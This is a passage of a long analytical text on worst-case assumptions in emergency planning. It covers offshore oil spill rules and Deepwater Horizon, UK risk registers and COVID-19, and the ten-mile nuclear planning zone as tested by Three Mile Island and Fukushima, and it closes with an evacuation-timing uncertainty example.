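An operator drilling a well estimates how much oil could escape in a day from an uncontrolled blowout, using what it knows of the reservoir or, if it knows too little, data from similar reservoirs nearby. The rule, in a copy published by the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), also requires the operator to discuss how it would respond if the well flowed for 30 days. The eCFR's *What information must I include in the “Worst case discharge scenario” appendix?* requires the plan to include the assumptions and calculations behind the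 volume and an analysis of where the oil could drift.

A pipeline operator calculates its worst case by adding the time it needs to detect a leak to the time it needs to shut the line down, multiplying the sum by the highest flow rate of the past year, and adding the oil that would drain out afterwards. If detection takes two hours, shutdown takes one, the line carries 1,000 barrels an hour and another 500 barrels would drain out, the worst case is 3,500 barrels. The operator can assume that its leak detection works as designed, whereas a chemical plant can't count on its alarms when it calculates its worst case. If nobody noticed the leak in this example for a day, the spill would be about seven times as large as the calculated worst case.

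The choice of 30 days for a well is also a judgement, because it assumes that someone will have stopped the flow within a month. Regulators use a different figure to decide how much money an operator must be able to produce after a spill. CustomsMobile's *How do I determine the worst case oil-spill discharge volume?* reproduces the rule, which sets the worst case for a well at four times the flow of the first 24 hours. That is much smaller than the worst case used to plan equipment for the same well.

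The Deepwater Horizon spill tested this way of planning. In April 2010 BP lost control of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people, and oil flowed for 87 days. In its exploration plan, BP had put the worst case for the well at 162,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later estimated that the real flow began at about 62,000 barrels a day and fell to about 53,000, for a total of 4.9 million barrels. (A federal court later settled on about 4 million.)

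BP's daily figure was therefore two and a half to three times the actual rate, and the spill lasted almost three times as long as the rule's 30 days. These errors nearly cancel. At 162,000 barrels a day for 30 days, the planned spill would have released 4.86 million barrels, about as much as the real one.

BP's regional spill plan listed enough skimmers, machines that lift oil off the water, to recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. Skimmers recovered about 3% of the oil, according to a government tally. That is about 150,000 barrels over the whole spill, or 1,700 a day. Comparing the two daily figures somewhat understates how well the skimmers performed, since there were never 500,000 barrels a day to collect, and much of the oil evaporated, dispersed, burned or went into BP's own vessels at the wellhead. But skimming still recovered only a small part of the oil that was there.

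Under the rule, an operator calculated the capacity figure, called effective daily recovery capacity, as 20% of the amount that the manufacturer said a skimmer could pump in 24 hours. The reduction allowed for darkness, waves and thickened oil. Caplis, who works for the US offshore safety regulator, writes in *How Much is Enough* that agencies adopted the metric after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 and compared the total with the worst-case volume. Caplis adds that the Deepwater Horizon spill showed this approach to be a major shortcoming.

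An invented example shows the problem with planning by pump capacity. A skimmer whose pump can handle 10,000 barrels a day counts for 2,000 in the plan. At sea, it can recover only the oil it meets. If its booms sweep a path 20 metres wide at 0.4 metres per second, through oil a tenth of a millimetre thick, it meets about 220 barrels in 12 hours of daylight. A better pump would not increase that amount. The plan compares the volume of oil with the volume the pumps can handle, and ignores how far the oil has spread across the sea.

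Planning for a larger worst case would not have corrected this. BP could have doubled its discharge estimate and still shown enough capacity on paper, so it may have had little reason to keep the estimate low. The plan also included little on how to stop the flow at its source, 1,500 metres down. While oil was still escaping, engineers built the cap that finally closed the well.

### A worst case that experts judge reasonable

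The UK government compares risks as different as floods, cyberattacks and pandemics in its National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document with a public version, the National Risk Register. Neither a fixed formula nor an operator's calculation would help with that comparison. For each risk, the government uses a reasonable worst case, a severe event that experts judge plausible enough to plan for, though not the worst that is physically possible. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes it as the worst plausible form of the risk, after assessors exclude highly unlikely variations.

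According to a government note on the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, the department responsible for a risk first agrees on the scenario, and expert groups challenge it. The department enters the scenario's likelihood and impacts in a spreadsheet only after this challenge. The results help officials draw up planning assumptions about consequences common to many emergencies. Departments and local emergency services then use this information to write plans and build capabilities, as the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains.

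Departments choose a scenario before estimating its likelihood, so the likelihood applies to that scenario and not to the hazard as a whole. Suppose floods that drive 10,000 people from their homes have a 4% chance of happening in five years, and floods that displace 100,000 have a 0.5% chance. A department that chooses the first scenario will report a more likely but less severe risk than one that chooses the second, even for the same rivers. Any comparison of floods with power cuts on the register therefore depends partly on what each department considered a reasonable scenario.

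#### The likelihood floor and the time horizon

The Cabinet Office describes the floor, the point below which a variation is too unlikely to consider, in words, not as a number. The UK government's 2015 method, described in chapter 3 of the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, did the same. Assessors excluded highly implausible versions of each event, then chose a "challenging" one. In practice, the responsible department and its experts decide where the floor is for each risk.

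The 2023 register sorts scenarios by their estimated chance of happening at least once within a set period, using five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Over five years, 0.2% is about one chance in 2,500 per year, so an event expected once in 3,000 years gets the same score as one expected once in a million years. Nobody has to defend the difference between two tiny probabilities that may both be wrong, but planners can't use the score to decide which of two very rare events deserves more attention.

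The time horizon affects how likely a risk appears on the chart. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that the 2023 register used two years for malicious risks and five years for all others. If an attack and an accident each have one chance in 300 of happening in any year, the attack has a 0.7% chance over two years and the accident a 1.7% chance over five. The accident is therefore placed one band higher, although the two are equally likely. The horizon has also changed between editions, so a risk could move on the chart without any change in the danger. It was five years in 2015, and a 2019 parliamentary answer, reposted in StreetGuide's *Emergencies* (2019), gave two years for both kinds of risk.

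Collins and colleagues' point about the number of reactors also applies here. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of 5 in 100,000 per year, one reactor has a 0.025% chance of a core melt in five years, well inside the lowest band. Ten reactors have about a 0.25% chance, in the next band up. The assessors must decide whether to assess the risk of an accident at a particular plant or anywhere in the country.

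#### Influenza and the pandemic that came

Before COVID-19, the UK treated an influenza pandemic as one of its most serious risks. In the reasonable worst case, up to half the population would fall ill and as many as 750,000 people would die. Officials assessed other new infectious diseases separately and assumed a much smaller outbreak. In the 2017 risk register, they assumed that several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die.

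COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The influenza scenario allowed for that many deaths, but it was for a different disease. In its 2011 strategy, the government assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so officials planned to treat the sick, vaccinate people when a vaccine arrived and cope with many deaths. They stockpiled antiviral drugs that work against influenza but not coronaviruses. They did not prepare to test people and trace their contacts on a large scale, or work out what a lockdown would do to schools and the economy.

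The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the 2011 strategy for covering only one type of pandemic and for giving too little weight to preventing spread and to the harm the response itself might do. It recommended that governments stop relying on a single reasonable worst case for each risk and assess a wider range of scenarios.

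Expecting influenza was reasonable. It had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and a planner in 2011 who had to choose one disease should probably have chosen it. The mistake was to base nearly all the preparations on that choice. According to the 2019 parliamentary answer, the scenarios were meant to illustrate what capabilities the country would need, and were never meant as predictions. An influenza scenario illustrates the need for antivirals and hospital beds very well, but it does not draw attention to a shortage of laboratories.

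By 2023 the government had changed its reasonable worst case to a more generic pandemic, which the Cabinet Office said reflected a broader range of possible outbreaks. In January 2025 the government replied to the inquiry and promised a national pandemic exercise for later that year. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published the same month, still used reasonable worst cases.

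A more generic scenario only partly meets the inquiry's aims. It stops planners from assuming influenza, but they cannot calculate how many tests or antiviral doses to buy for a disease with no stated properties. Several specific scenarios, such as one disease that spreads before symptoms appear and another that mainly affects children, would show which preparations are useful for all of them and which for only one. After reviewing the risk assessment's method in 2021, the engineers' academy also recommended using scenarios to explore uncertainty.

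### A set of standard scenarios

The United States tried planning from several scenarios after the attacks of September 2001. The White House's Homeland Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security developed 15 National Planning Scenarios, which the department released in July 2005. They ranged from a nuclear explosion in a city to contaminated food. Federal, state and local agencies were meant to use the same events to work out what capabilities they would all need, which is the basis of capability-based planning.

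Ding notes in *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* that 12 of the 15 scenarios were deliberate attacks. The other three were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. Ding adds that the scenarios generally reflected what terrorists were suspected of being able to do. Suspected capability can show that an attack is possible, but it gives little indication of how often to expect one.

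The mix of scenarios works as a set of weights, even though officials did not need to rank them by likelihood. An agency that gives each scenario equal attention spends 80% of its effort on attacks. Assuming effort is about equally useful everywhere, that makes sense only if attacks account for about 80% of the harm that preparation could avert. A small group at the centre of government had chosen that figure for thousands of agencies by deciding what went on the list, and nobody had to defend it because it did not have to be stated.

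The imbalance mattered less than it might have, because different events often need the same response. One scenario was an attack on a chlorine tank, but firefighters would need the same masks, warnings and evacuation routes if a valve failed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most preparedness capabilities apply to all emergencies, and that the exceptions were those for preventing terrorist attacks. The list therefore distorted spending on prevention and specialised equipment more than it distorted basic emergency response.

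Listing an event also did not mean that anyone was ready for it. Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in August 2005, a month after the release of a set of scenarios that included a major hurricane. That was too little time for the scenarios to make much difference, but progress stayed slow afterwards. The Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process* blamed the way federal agencies worked together. A set of 15 detailed scenarios gives planners a common starting point, but each scenario needs its own plan that many agencies have to agree on.

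### When each kind of assumption suits

An emergency plan can fail even when it assumes a severe enough event, although severity is what people usually question. The well blowout BP planned for was about as large as the real one at Macondo, and the influenza pandemic the UK planned for was deadlier than COVID-19 turned out to be. BP's plan failed because it didn't match the equipment to the blowout it assumed, and the UK's failed because it assumed a particular kind of disease as well as a number of deaths. A reviewer can look for both faults without knowing how likely the event is, by asking how each item in the plan would work during the event and which items would be useless in an equally severe event of a different kind.

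The choice between the four depends mainly on how similar the hazards are and on who has the knowledge to judge them.

| Kind of assumption | Who judges what is too unlikely | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed worst case (US chemical plants) | The regulator, once for all sites | Many similar sites, harm that is well understood, and little local expertise | Misses whatever the definition leaves out, such as several vessels failing together or an unlisted substance |
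| Operator's own worst case (US offshore oil) | The operator, within the regulator's formula | Sites that differ greatly, where the operator has the best data | The operator satisfies the formula on paper with equipment that cannot do the job |
| Reasonable worst case (UK risk assessment) | The responsible department and its experts | Very different hazards that compete for attention and have no common formula | One scenario comes to stand for every form of the hazard |
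| Set of standard scenarios (US National Planning Scenarios) | Central government, when it draws up the list | Many agencies that have to train and buy equipment together | The mix of scenarios sets priorities that nobody has justified, and plans for each one take years |

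## Setting the size of the plan: the ten-mile zone around US reactors

State officials had asked the NRC to name a single accident to plan for, which would also have settled the size of the plan. From the amount of radioactive material one accident releases and the local weather, terrain and population, a planner can work out how far dangerous doses would reach. Collins and colleagues instead used a spectrum of accidents, ranging from ones that people outside the plant fence would hardly notice to a melted core in a burst containment. Because these accidents would not all affect the same area, they needed a rule for choosing one radius.

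### Four possible rules

The task force considered basing the distance on risk, on probability, on cost-effectiveness or on consequences.

Under a rule based on risk, planners would multiply the probability of each accident by its harm. The plan would extend to the distance at which the result fell to an acceptable level, such as the level people already accept from other hazards. Someone would first have to decide what level is acceptable, which the task force considered outside its job.

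A rule based on probability alone would leave out every accident rarer than some cut-off. Officials had no such cut-off for storms and floods, and the choice of one would have greatly changed what the plan covered. By the Reactor Safety Study's figures, a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would have excluded all core melts, while a cut-off of 1 in a million would have included most of the very large releases. The size of the plan would have depended on the absolute probabilities that Lewis and colleagues were disputing.

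Under a cost-effectiveness rule, planners would add miles to the zone until the next mile cost more than the harm it averted. They would need the same disputed probabilities, a dollar value for that harm, and an estimate of how well evacuation works. The task force set this rule aside too, but it did consider cost. Collins and colleagues expected their guidance to require no large increase in resources, because planning at recently licensed plants already extended well beyond the small area regulators used when approving a site.

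The task force therefore based the zone's size on consequences. It asked what harm each type of accident could do to people at each distance, and where prepared action would reduce that harm. It considered probability only in deciding how to treat the very worst releases.

### How the accidents lead to ten miles

The protective action guides refer to the projected dose, which is what someone would receive if nobody took protective action. The guides were 1 to 5 rem for the whole body and 5 to 25 rem for the thyroid, the gland in the neck that absorbs radioactive iodine. An analyst can calculate how the projected dose from an accident falls with distance and find where it drops below the guide. Beyond that distance, there is no case for evacuating anyone.

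The task force applied this to three groups of accidents:

- **Design-basis accidents.** These are the accidents that regulators require a plant to withstand with its containment intact. The task force took dose calculations from plants' licensing files, which assumed unfavourable weather. With the higher guides, no site needed protective action beyond ten miles. With the lowest thyroid guide, more than 70% of plants still did not.
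- **Lesser core melts.** In melts through the containment floor, the ground holds back much of the radioactive material, so doses above the guides would generally stay within ten miles.
- **The worst core melts.** If the containment bursts, doses can exceed the guides far beyond ten miles. Early deaths and injuries, however, would fall mostly within that distance, so prepared action there could prevent most of them.

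For design-basis accidents and lesser melts, the zone covers the people who might receive more than a few rem. For the worst releases, the task force raised the threshold to something like 200 rem, the dose at which serious early injuries begin, because such releases are improbable. Ten miles is a compromise between the two thresholds. The zone would have been several times wider if the task force had applied the guides to the worst releases as well, though a much smaller zone might have been enough if it had considered only early deaths.

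The task force also used the Reactor Safety Study to calculate the chance that doses would exceed the guides at various distances downwind, given that a core had melted. The doses included radiation from the passing cloud, material on the ground and inhaled material. The calculation assumed that nobody sheltered or left.

| Distance from the reactor | Chance of exceeding the guides after a core melt |
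|---|---|
| 2 miles | 70% |
| 5 miles | 40% |
| 10 miles | 30% |

The chance in these figures falls by only ten percentage points between five miles and ten, with no sudden drop at the boundary, so they give no reason to choose ten miles in particular. The curve for 200 rem, which the NRC printed on the same graph as the curves for lower doses, does fall steeply at around ten miles, and is therefore a better reason for ending the zone there than the guides are.

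Multiplying the study's core-melt frequency by the 30% gives 0.00005 × 0.3 = 0.000015 per reactor-year. The task force multiplied this by the 500 reactor-years it expected over the next few years and got 0.75%, which it rounded to a 1% chance that people ten miles from some US reactor would face doses above the guides during that period. If core melts were ten times as frequent as the study estimated, the chance would be about 7%.

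The ten-mile radius is approximate in practice. The NRC's table of recommended distances gives "about 10 mile radius", with a note that planners should adjust it for population, terrain, roads and local boundaries. Officials have to plan for the whole circle because they cannot know in advance which part will be affected, but the first response would usually involve only a section of it. A circle with a ten-mile radius covers 314 square miles. If the wind carried the plume into a wedge 67.5 degrees wide, one of the widths the task force used in studying how long winds persist, the affected area would be 59 square miles, less than a fifth of the circle.

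Collins and colleagues wanted plans inside the zone to cover a warning system, a chain of command, emergency operations centres with alternative sites, places to monitor radiation, training for emergency workers and a procedure for testing the plan. Most of this costs little more for a somewhat larger zone, but the number of people to warn and move grows with the area, as does the number of local authorities that have to agree.

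### The 50-mile zone for food

The task force proposed a second zone, with a radius of about 50 miles, for radioactive material that people eat or drink. Milk can be unsafe even where the air stayed safe to breathe, because cows graze over a wide area and pass iodine into their milk, which can give a large dose to an infant's small thyroid.

The distance depends heavily on the guide. The task force expected federal health officials to recommend moving cows to stored feed at a projected dose of about 1.5 rem to an infant's thyroid. Under the existing guideline of 10 rem, a radius of about 25 miles would have been enough, according to the NRC's table. The expected change in this threshold therefore doubled the radius and quadrupled the area.

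The task force judged that the chance of doses exceeding the food guides at 50 miles was about the same as the chance of doses exceeding the plume guides at ten miles. Before the plume traveled 50 miles, changing winds would spread it out and much of the material would settle out. The 50-mile circle covers 25 times the area of the ten-mile one, but the planning in it is much lighter because officials have hours or days to act. They need to know where the dairies are, including any outside the circle that process milk from inside it. The task force saw no need to stockpile emergency animal feed.

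### What an error in the probabilities would change

An invented example shows how much more a mistake in the mix of core melts matters to these distances than a mistake in their overall frequency. Suppose there are only two kinds of melt. One in four bursts the containment, and then there is a 90% chance that doses ten miles downwind exceed the guides. The other three go through the floor, with a 10% chance of exceeding the guides at ten miles. The combined chance is:

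0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Now suppose the analysts underestimated one or both kinds by a factor of ten. The table gives frequencies per 100,000 reactor-years.

| What is ten times as frequent | Core melts | Chance of exceeding the guides at ten miles after a melt | Accidents that exceed the guides at ten miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind (the original estimate) | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Both kinds | 50 | 30% | 15 |
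| Only melts that burst the containment | 16 | 72% | 12 |
| Only melts through the floor | 39 | 13% | 5 |

The 30% figure holds if the analysts underestimated the frequency of both kinds equally. If only the bursts are more frequent than estimated, people beyond ten miles would need protection after most core melts, and officials would usually have to improvise it.

The three arguments for ten miles differ in how vulnerable they are to this. The first comes from licensing calculations for specific accidents and uses no melt probabilities. The argument from the worst releases depends on how large they are and how doses fall with distance, so it fails only if the analysts underestimated the releases. The argument from lesser melts is the vulnerable one, because it matters only if most melts are in fact lesser ones.

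Real errors are also unlikely to change the probability of every kind of accident by the same factor. For example, Lewis and colleagues thought the study had handled common causes badly. One such cause, a large earthquake, could start a core melt, damage the systems that protect the containment and block the roads out. Severe releases would then be a larger share of the total, and evacuation would be harder. Planners who rely on conditional probabilities should therefore ask which causes the analysts underestimated, as well as by how much.

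### How far the zone rested on the disputed study

The task force gave two accounts of its reliance on the Reactor Safety Study. In a note near the front of the report, Collins and colleagues acknowledged that reviewers had debated the study and wrote that calculations based on it "served to confirm" their judgement. In an appendix, after presenting the probabilities of exceeding the guides, they wrote that they had based the ten-mile zone "in part" on them. If the study were worthless, the zone would still stand under the first account but would lose some of its support under the second.

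The second account fits the derivation better. Two of the three arguments for ten miles concern core melts, and the task force's information about core melts came largely from the study. Licensing calculations alone could have justified a zone of up to about ten miles at most plants, but no one could have used them to judge whether ten miles was enough once a core had melted.

Also, in the first account, the study "served to confirm" only the judgement that planning for *some* generic distance is prudent and useful. A reader could accept that judgement and still prefer five miles or twenty.

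Even so, none of the three arguments for the zone uses the absolute frequency of core melts, the study's most doubtful number. This made it easier for regulators to keep the zone while rejecting the study's overall risk figure. In July 1979 the NRC's staff recommended a policy statement endorsing both zones, and the commissioners adopted them that October.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island happened after the task force's report but before its zones were adopted, so Pennsylvania had no ten-mile plan. Local plans covered five miles. The most important advice to the public came on Friday 30 March 1979, two days after the accident began.

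That morning some NRC officials misinterpreted a burst of radiation and recommended an immediate evacuation, according to President Carter's commission on the accident. Others tried to withdraw the recommendation. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then told Governor Dick Thornburgh that nobody needed to evacuate, but suggested that people up to five miles downwind stay indoors for half an hour. It says Thornburgh then advised everyone within ten miles, in every direction, to stay inside, and later that day advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

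Over the weekend, NRC officials feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might explode. Later calculations showed that this fear was mistaken, but at the time, counties that had planned for five miles tried to write plans for ten miles and then for twenty, an area with about 650,000 people and 13 hospitals.

Investigators later estimated that nobody off the site received more than about 0.1 rem, a tenth of the lowest whole-body dose that warranted action under 1978 standards. There were no radiation injuries for a larger zone to prevent, but a ten-mile plan would still have helped over the weekend, when officials were drawing up evacuation routes for a possible explosion.

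Thornburgh advised a few thousand people to leave. More than 100,000 left, according to *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an article on the engineering-history site ETHW, and most could go home by 4 April. A zone boundary evidently does not determine who evacuates. If people outside the zone leave first, they can fill the roads that people nearer the plant need, and the task force's evacuation calculations did not allow for that. The President's Commission concluded that the accident's most serious health effect was mental distress and held NRC officials partly responsible for the public's anxiety.

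The accident also exposed a weakness in the guides. In *Planning for Rare Events*, an overview of a 1980 workshop on nuclear accidents, Lathrop observed that emergency plans assumed a clear initiating event and a known dose. At Three Mile Island, the accident developed slowly, and for three days nobody could be sure what state the reactor was in. A guide of 1 to 5 rem did not help officials decide how to respond to a hydrogen bubble that might explode.

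A projected dose depends on a release that may never happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an explosion that would give people nearby 50 rem. Their average projected dose is 0.5 rem, which is below the lowest guide, but the dose after an explosion is far above it. The guides do not specify which number an official should use, and people would leave only if the official used the second. Distance, warning times and a chain of command are still useful, but somebody has to decide how likely a release must be before people should move.

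### Fukushima and the 50-mile advice

The Fukushima Daiichi accident followed the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. Japanese officials began with a small evacuation area and widened it repeatedly, as the table shows.

| Date in 2011 | Advice | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Evacuate | 3 km (about 2 miles) |
| 12 March | Evacuate | 10 km, then 20 km (about 12 miles) |
| 15 March | Stay indoors | 20 to 30 km (12 to 19 miles) |
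| 16 March | US citizens to evacuate | 80 km (50 miles) |
| 22 April | Evacuate contaminated areas, mainly to the northwest | Up to about 50 km (30 miles) |

The first evacuation order came within hours of the tsunami, as Scientific American reported, and the evacuation area reached 20 kilometres about a day later. Collins and colleagues had expected roughly this kind of expansion, although some people had to move several times as the area grew.

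At two of the three Fukushima reactors, the first release also came later than the 1978 planning basis assumed. *Fukushima and Emergency Planning* (Specter, 2013) lists the delay between shutdown and the first release to the air as about 13 hours for Unit 1, 42 for Unit 3 and 70 to 80 for Unit 2. The 1978 range was half an hour to a day.

#### Where the 50 miles came from

At first, US regulators agreed with the protective areas Japan had set. On 13 March the NRC called the US ten-mile standard "roughly equivalent" to Japan's 20 kilometres. Shortly before it changed its advice, the NRC still held that Japan's evacuation and sheltering areas matched what it would suggest in the US for projected doses of 1 rem to the whole body or 5 rem to the thyroid. On 16 March, the US government advised its citizens within 50 miles of the plant to evacuate, or to take shelter if they could not leave safely.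 The distance puzzled some observers, Scientific American noted at the time, because US guidelines set a much smaller standard perimeter.

In a letter to Senator Jim Webb that June, the NRC (2011) explained that its staff had known little about the state of the plant and had run two computer calculations on assumed releases. In the first, the containment of Unit 2 failed completely and released unfiltered material for about ten hours, in weather that kept the plume concentrated. The results were:

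| Distance | Projected whole-body dose |
|---|---|
| 10 miles | 95 rem |
| 20 miles | 63 rem |
| 30 miles | 37 rem |
| 50 miles | 8.1 rem |

The projected dose at 50 miles, where the calculation stopped, was still eight times the 1-rem guide, so on these assumptions doses would have fallen below the guide only farther out. The second calculation assumed damage to two reactors and to all the used fuel in Unit 4's storage pool, but in weather that dispersed the material better. The agency described both calculations as conservative, rough estimates that might not match any real release.

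The assumed releases did not match the real one. The first calculation assumed that Unit 2 alone would release 19 million curies of iodine-131 and 2.5 million of caesium-137. Specter reproduces estimates of 5.4 million and 0.35 million curies for all three damaged reactors together. NRC staff had therefore assumed that one reactor would release between three and four times as much iodine and seven times as much caesium as all three did, and that it would do so within hours. The real releases continued for much longer.

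The NRC defended the advice as prudent given what staff knew. It added that Japan had since raised its estimate of the release and extended protective actions well beyond 12 miles. The NRC's response is a fair defence of acting on limited information, but the later Japanese measures do not confirm the staff's calculation, because they covered particular contaminated areas rather than a 50-mile circle. NRC staff had treated a possible release as the projected one, which resolved the problem Lathrop described. If officials at Three Mile Island had done the same with the hydrogen bubble, they would have ordered a large evacuation for an explosion that could not happen.

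#### What the instruments found

US aircraft and ground teams measured radiation around the plant from 17 to 19 March. Readings were below 1.19 millirem an hour along the coast, as far south as Tokyo, and due west of the plant, but they exceeded 12.5 millirem an hour in a strip to the northwest, beyond the 12-mile evacuation zone (Government Executive, *Japanese radiation levels could have triggered larger evacuation area under U.S. guidelines*, 2011).

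Someone who stayed outdoors at 12.5 millirem an hour would receive 1 rem in 80 hours, just over three days. At 1.19 millirem an hour, the same dose would take five weeks. By the lowest US guide, there was therefore a case for evacuating the northwestern strip beyond Japan's 12-mile zone, but little case for evacuating most of the remaining area out to 50 miles. An NRC spokesman said that, in the circumstances, his agency would have recommended a larger evacuation area than Japan's.

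People in parts of the northwestern strip waited until 22 April for an order to leave. The delay casts serious doubt on the task force's expectation that officials could act ad hoc beyond the planning zone. Officials were held up because they had not decided in advance what level of ground contamination would justify moving people who lived outside the zone. The distance itself was not the obstacle, since measurements showed within about a week where the contamination was.

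A United Nations scientific committee later estimated that adults from the evacuated areas received less than 1 rem on average in the first year. Evacuation had spared some of them as much as 5 rem. The radiation caused no early deaths.

#### Deaths from the evacuation

In the short term, the Fukushima evacuation killed more people than radiation did. Staff moved patients from hospitals and nursing homes on long bus rides, sometimes without medical care, and a parliamentary commission linked at least 60 deaths by the end of March to these evacuations. Specter attributes over 1,100 deaths to excessive evacuation and long-term sheltering. His figure deserves some caution because it comes from a 2013 commentary that argued for beneficial effects of low radiation, but the official count has since grown to more than 2,300. Fukushima Prefecture certified these deaths as related to the disaster,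 through causes such as exhaustion, interrupted treatment and the strain of displacement. The count includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami as well as by radiation.

About 150,000 people left their homes in the Fukushima evacuation, so 1,100 deaths would be about 0.7% of them. Radiation protection agencies commonly assume that each rem raises a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer by about 5 in 10,000, although researchers dispute whether that holds at low doses. On that assumption, an evacuation that killed 0.7% of those who left would have to spare each of them about 15 rem to prevent as many deaths as it caused, and the Fukushima evacuation spared people 5 rem at most.

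The comparison is too simple to show that evacuating was wrong. The people who ordered the evacuation did not know how large the release would be, and some of the deaths came from years of displacement that a short evacuation would not have caused. Most of those who died were elderly, while radiation would have threatened children more. But the comparison suggests that moving frail patients quickly from moderate distances was more dangerous than the radiation they escaped.

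### The case for a larger zone

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an American anti-nuclear group, drew a different lesson from the 50-mile advice. It argued in 2012 that in a similar accident in the United States, only a small fraction of the people within 50 miles would be evacuated, because NRC rules require zones of only ten miles. It asked the NRC to extend the zone to 25 miles, citing the large evacuations after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

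The strongest part of this argument is the number of people involved. Few Americans lived within 50 miles of Fukushima Daiichi. About 17 million people lived within 50 miles of Indian Point, a plant near New York City that has since closed, and planners had prepared only for the 366,000 or so within ten miles. Patricia Milligan, an NRC adviser quoted by Scientific American, said that ten miles gave officials a reasonable basis and that they could expand the zone if needed. They could plausibly extend it to 12 or 15 miles in one direction, but it is much harder to believe they could expand it to cover millions of people in a metropolitan area, where the roads would be full before anyone gave an order.

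The 50-mile advice, however, was based on releases that did not happen, and even at Fukushima the area beyond 12 miles that needed early evacuation was a strip. A 25-mile circle has 6.25 times the area of a ten-mile one. If the budget for emergency planning stayed the same, spending per square mile would fall by 84%, and the people nearest the reactor would have the most to lose. A larger zone might also encourage officials to evacuate all of it.

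A more modest version of the proposal avoids most of these costs. Officials could keep detailed preparations within ten miles and, for the area beyond, decide in advance who will measure contamination, what readings will justify an evacuation, and which authority will order it. At Fukushima, this would have dealt with the northwestern strip better than a larger circle of sirens and bus routes.

### The case for a smaller zone

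Specter, a nuclear consultant, argued that US plans prepare to move too many people too far. He starts from how steeply the risk of early death rises with dose. According to the curve he takes from the Reactor Safety Study, a dose of 400 rad (about the same as 400 rem here) kills about 70% of people within 60 days with minimal medical treatment. Half that dose kills about 0.3%. Because a plume also thins as it travels, Specter concludes that the danger of early death extends less than two miles from the reactor in almost all cases.

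He then compares older and newer estimates of what a damaged reactor would release. A 1982 study by Sandia National Laboratories assumed that a very severe release would begin an hour and a half after shutdown and contain 45% of the reactor's iodine and 67% of its caesium. In 2012 the NRC published calculations for three hypothetical accidents at Peach Bottom in which the plant loses all its electric power. The releases began after 8 to 20 hours and contained 1.3% to 11.5% of the iodine and less than 2% of the caesium. The estimates for Fukushima, where the reactors were similar and also lost power, were 3.3% of the iodine and 1.9% of the caesium.

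If these figures are typical, planning for the worst releases no longer requires a ten-mile zone. People close to the plant would have hours to leave, and few people farther away would be in danger of early death even if they stayed.

The agreement between Fukushima and Peach Bottom is good evidence about one type of accident at one type of reactor, but weaker evidence about the full range of accidents. An accident that bypassed the containment, or in which an earthquake damaged it early, could release more material and release it sooner. The calculated frequencies for the three Peach Bottom accidents range from 3 in ten million to 3 in a million per year, and an overlooked failure matters most when the calculated frequencies are this low.

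Specter's two-mile zone also differs from the guides in purpose. It is based on the risk of early deaths, while the guides exist mainly to limit later cancers. Doses of 1 to 5 rem do not cause early deaths, but projected doses of that size can extend well past two miles after a modest release. Anyone who uses early deaths to justify the smaller zone therefore has to argue that a few rem is not enough reason to move people. After Fukushima, that argument is much easier to make for hospital patients than for families with young children who can leave by car in an hour.

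Specter mainly criticizes evacuating the entire ten-mile zone, which planners can avoid without shrinking the zone. The task force expected the first response to involve only part of it. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1992 manual, which Specter quotes, likewise tells officials to weigh the radiation risk an action would avoid against the risk of the action itself. Under a ten-mile plan that follows this advice, officials might evacuate two miles around the plant and a few miles downwind, and tell everyone else to stay indoors and wait for instructions. The plan would need to keep hospitals staffed and supplied while their patients sheltered, and to provide ambulances with medical crews in case the patients later had to leave.

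## Testing the plan with sensitivity and uncertainty analysis

Whether officials should evacuate people or tell them to stay indoors depends largely on how long it takes for a release to begin and how long it takes to evacuate everyone. Planners know neither time exactly when they write the plan, but they can work out how often the plan would fail over the range of times they consider possible, and whether a better estimate would make them change the plan.

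In an uncertainty analysis, analysts carry the uncertainty in all the inputs through a model to get a range of results. In a sensitivity analysis, they change inputs to see which ones affect the result or the decision. Planners should care most about the decision, because an input can make a result very uncertain without affecting what anyone should do.

### An example: will people get out in time?

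The analysis should start from a decision. Suppose officials near an invented plant are considering extra buses and traffic control, which would cut the median evacuation time from 5 hours to 3. They agree beforehand to pay for them if evacuation would then finish too late in at least 10 fewer accidents out of every 100. (A fuller analysis would replace this rule of thumb with a break-even probability, the accident probability above which a preparation is worth its cost.)

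Next they list the inputs and give each a range. Here there are only two, both counted from the moment the plant raises the alarm:

- **Warning time**, until the release begins, has a median of 8 hours and an error factor of 4. There is a 5% chance that it exceeds 32 hours and a 5% chance that it is under 2.
- **Evacuation time**, until the last people are out, has a median of 5 hours and an error factor of 2, so there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 10 hours.

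Both are lognormal, meaning that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and for now they are independent.

In a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer draws one value at random for each input, runs the model, records the result and starts again. In this case it only has to check whether the evacuation took longer than the warning. Over many draws, evacuation finishes too late in about 31% of cases. With two lognormal inputs, a formula gives the same answer:

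P(too late) = Φ( ln(5/8) / √(0.843² + 0.421²) ) = Φ(−0.50) = 0.31

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard deviations of the two logarithms, 0.843 and 0.421, are the logarithms of the error factors divided by 1.645. A planner who compared only the medians would have found a three-hour margin.

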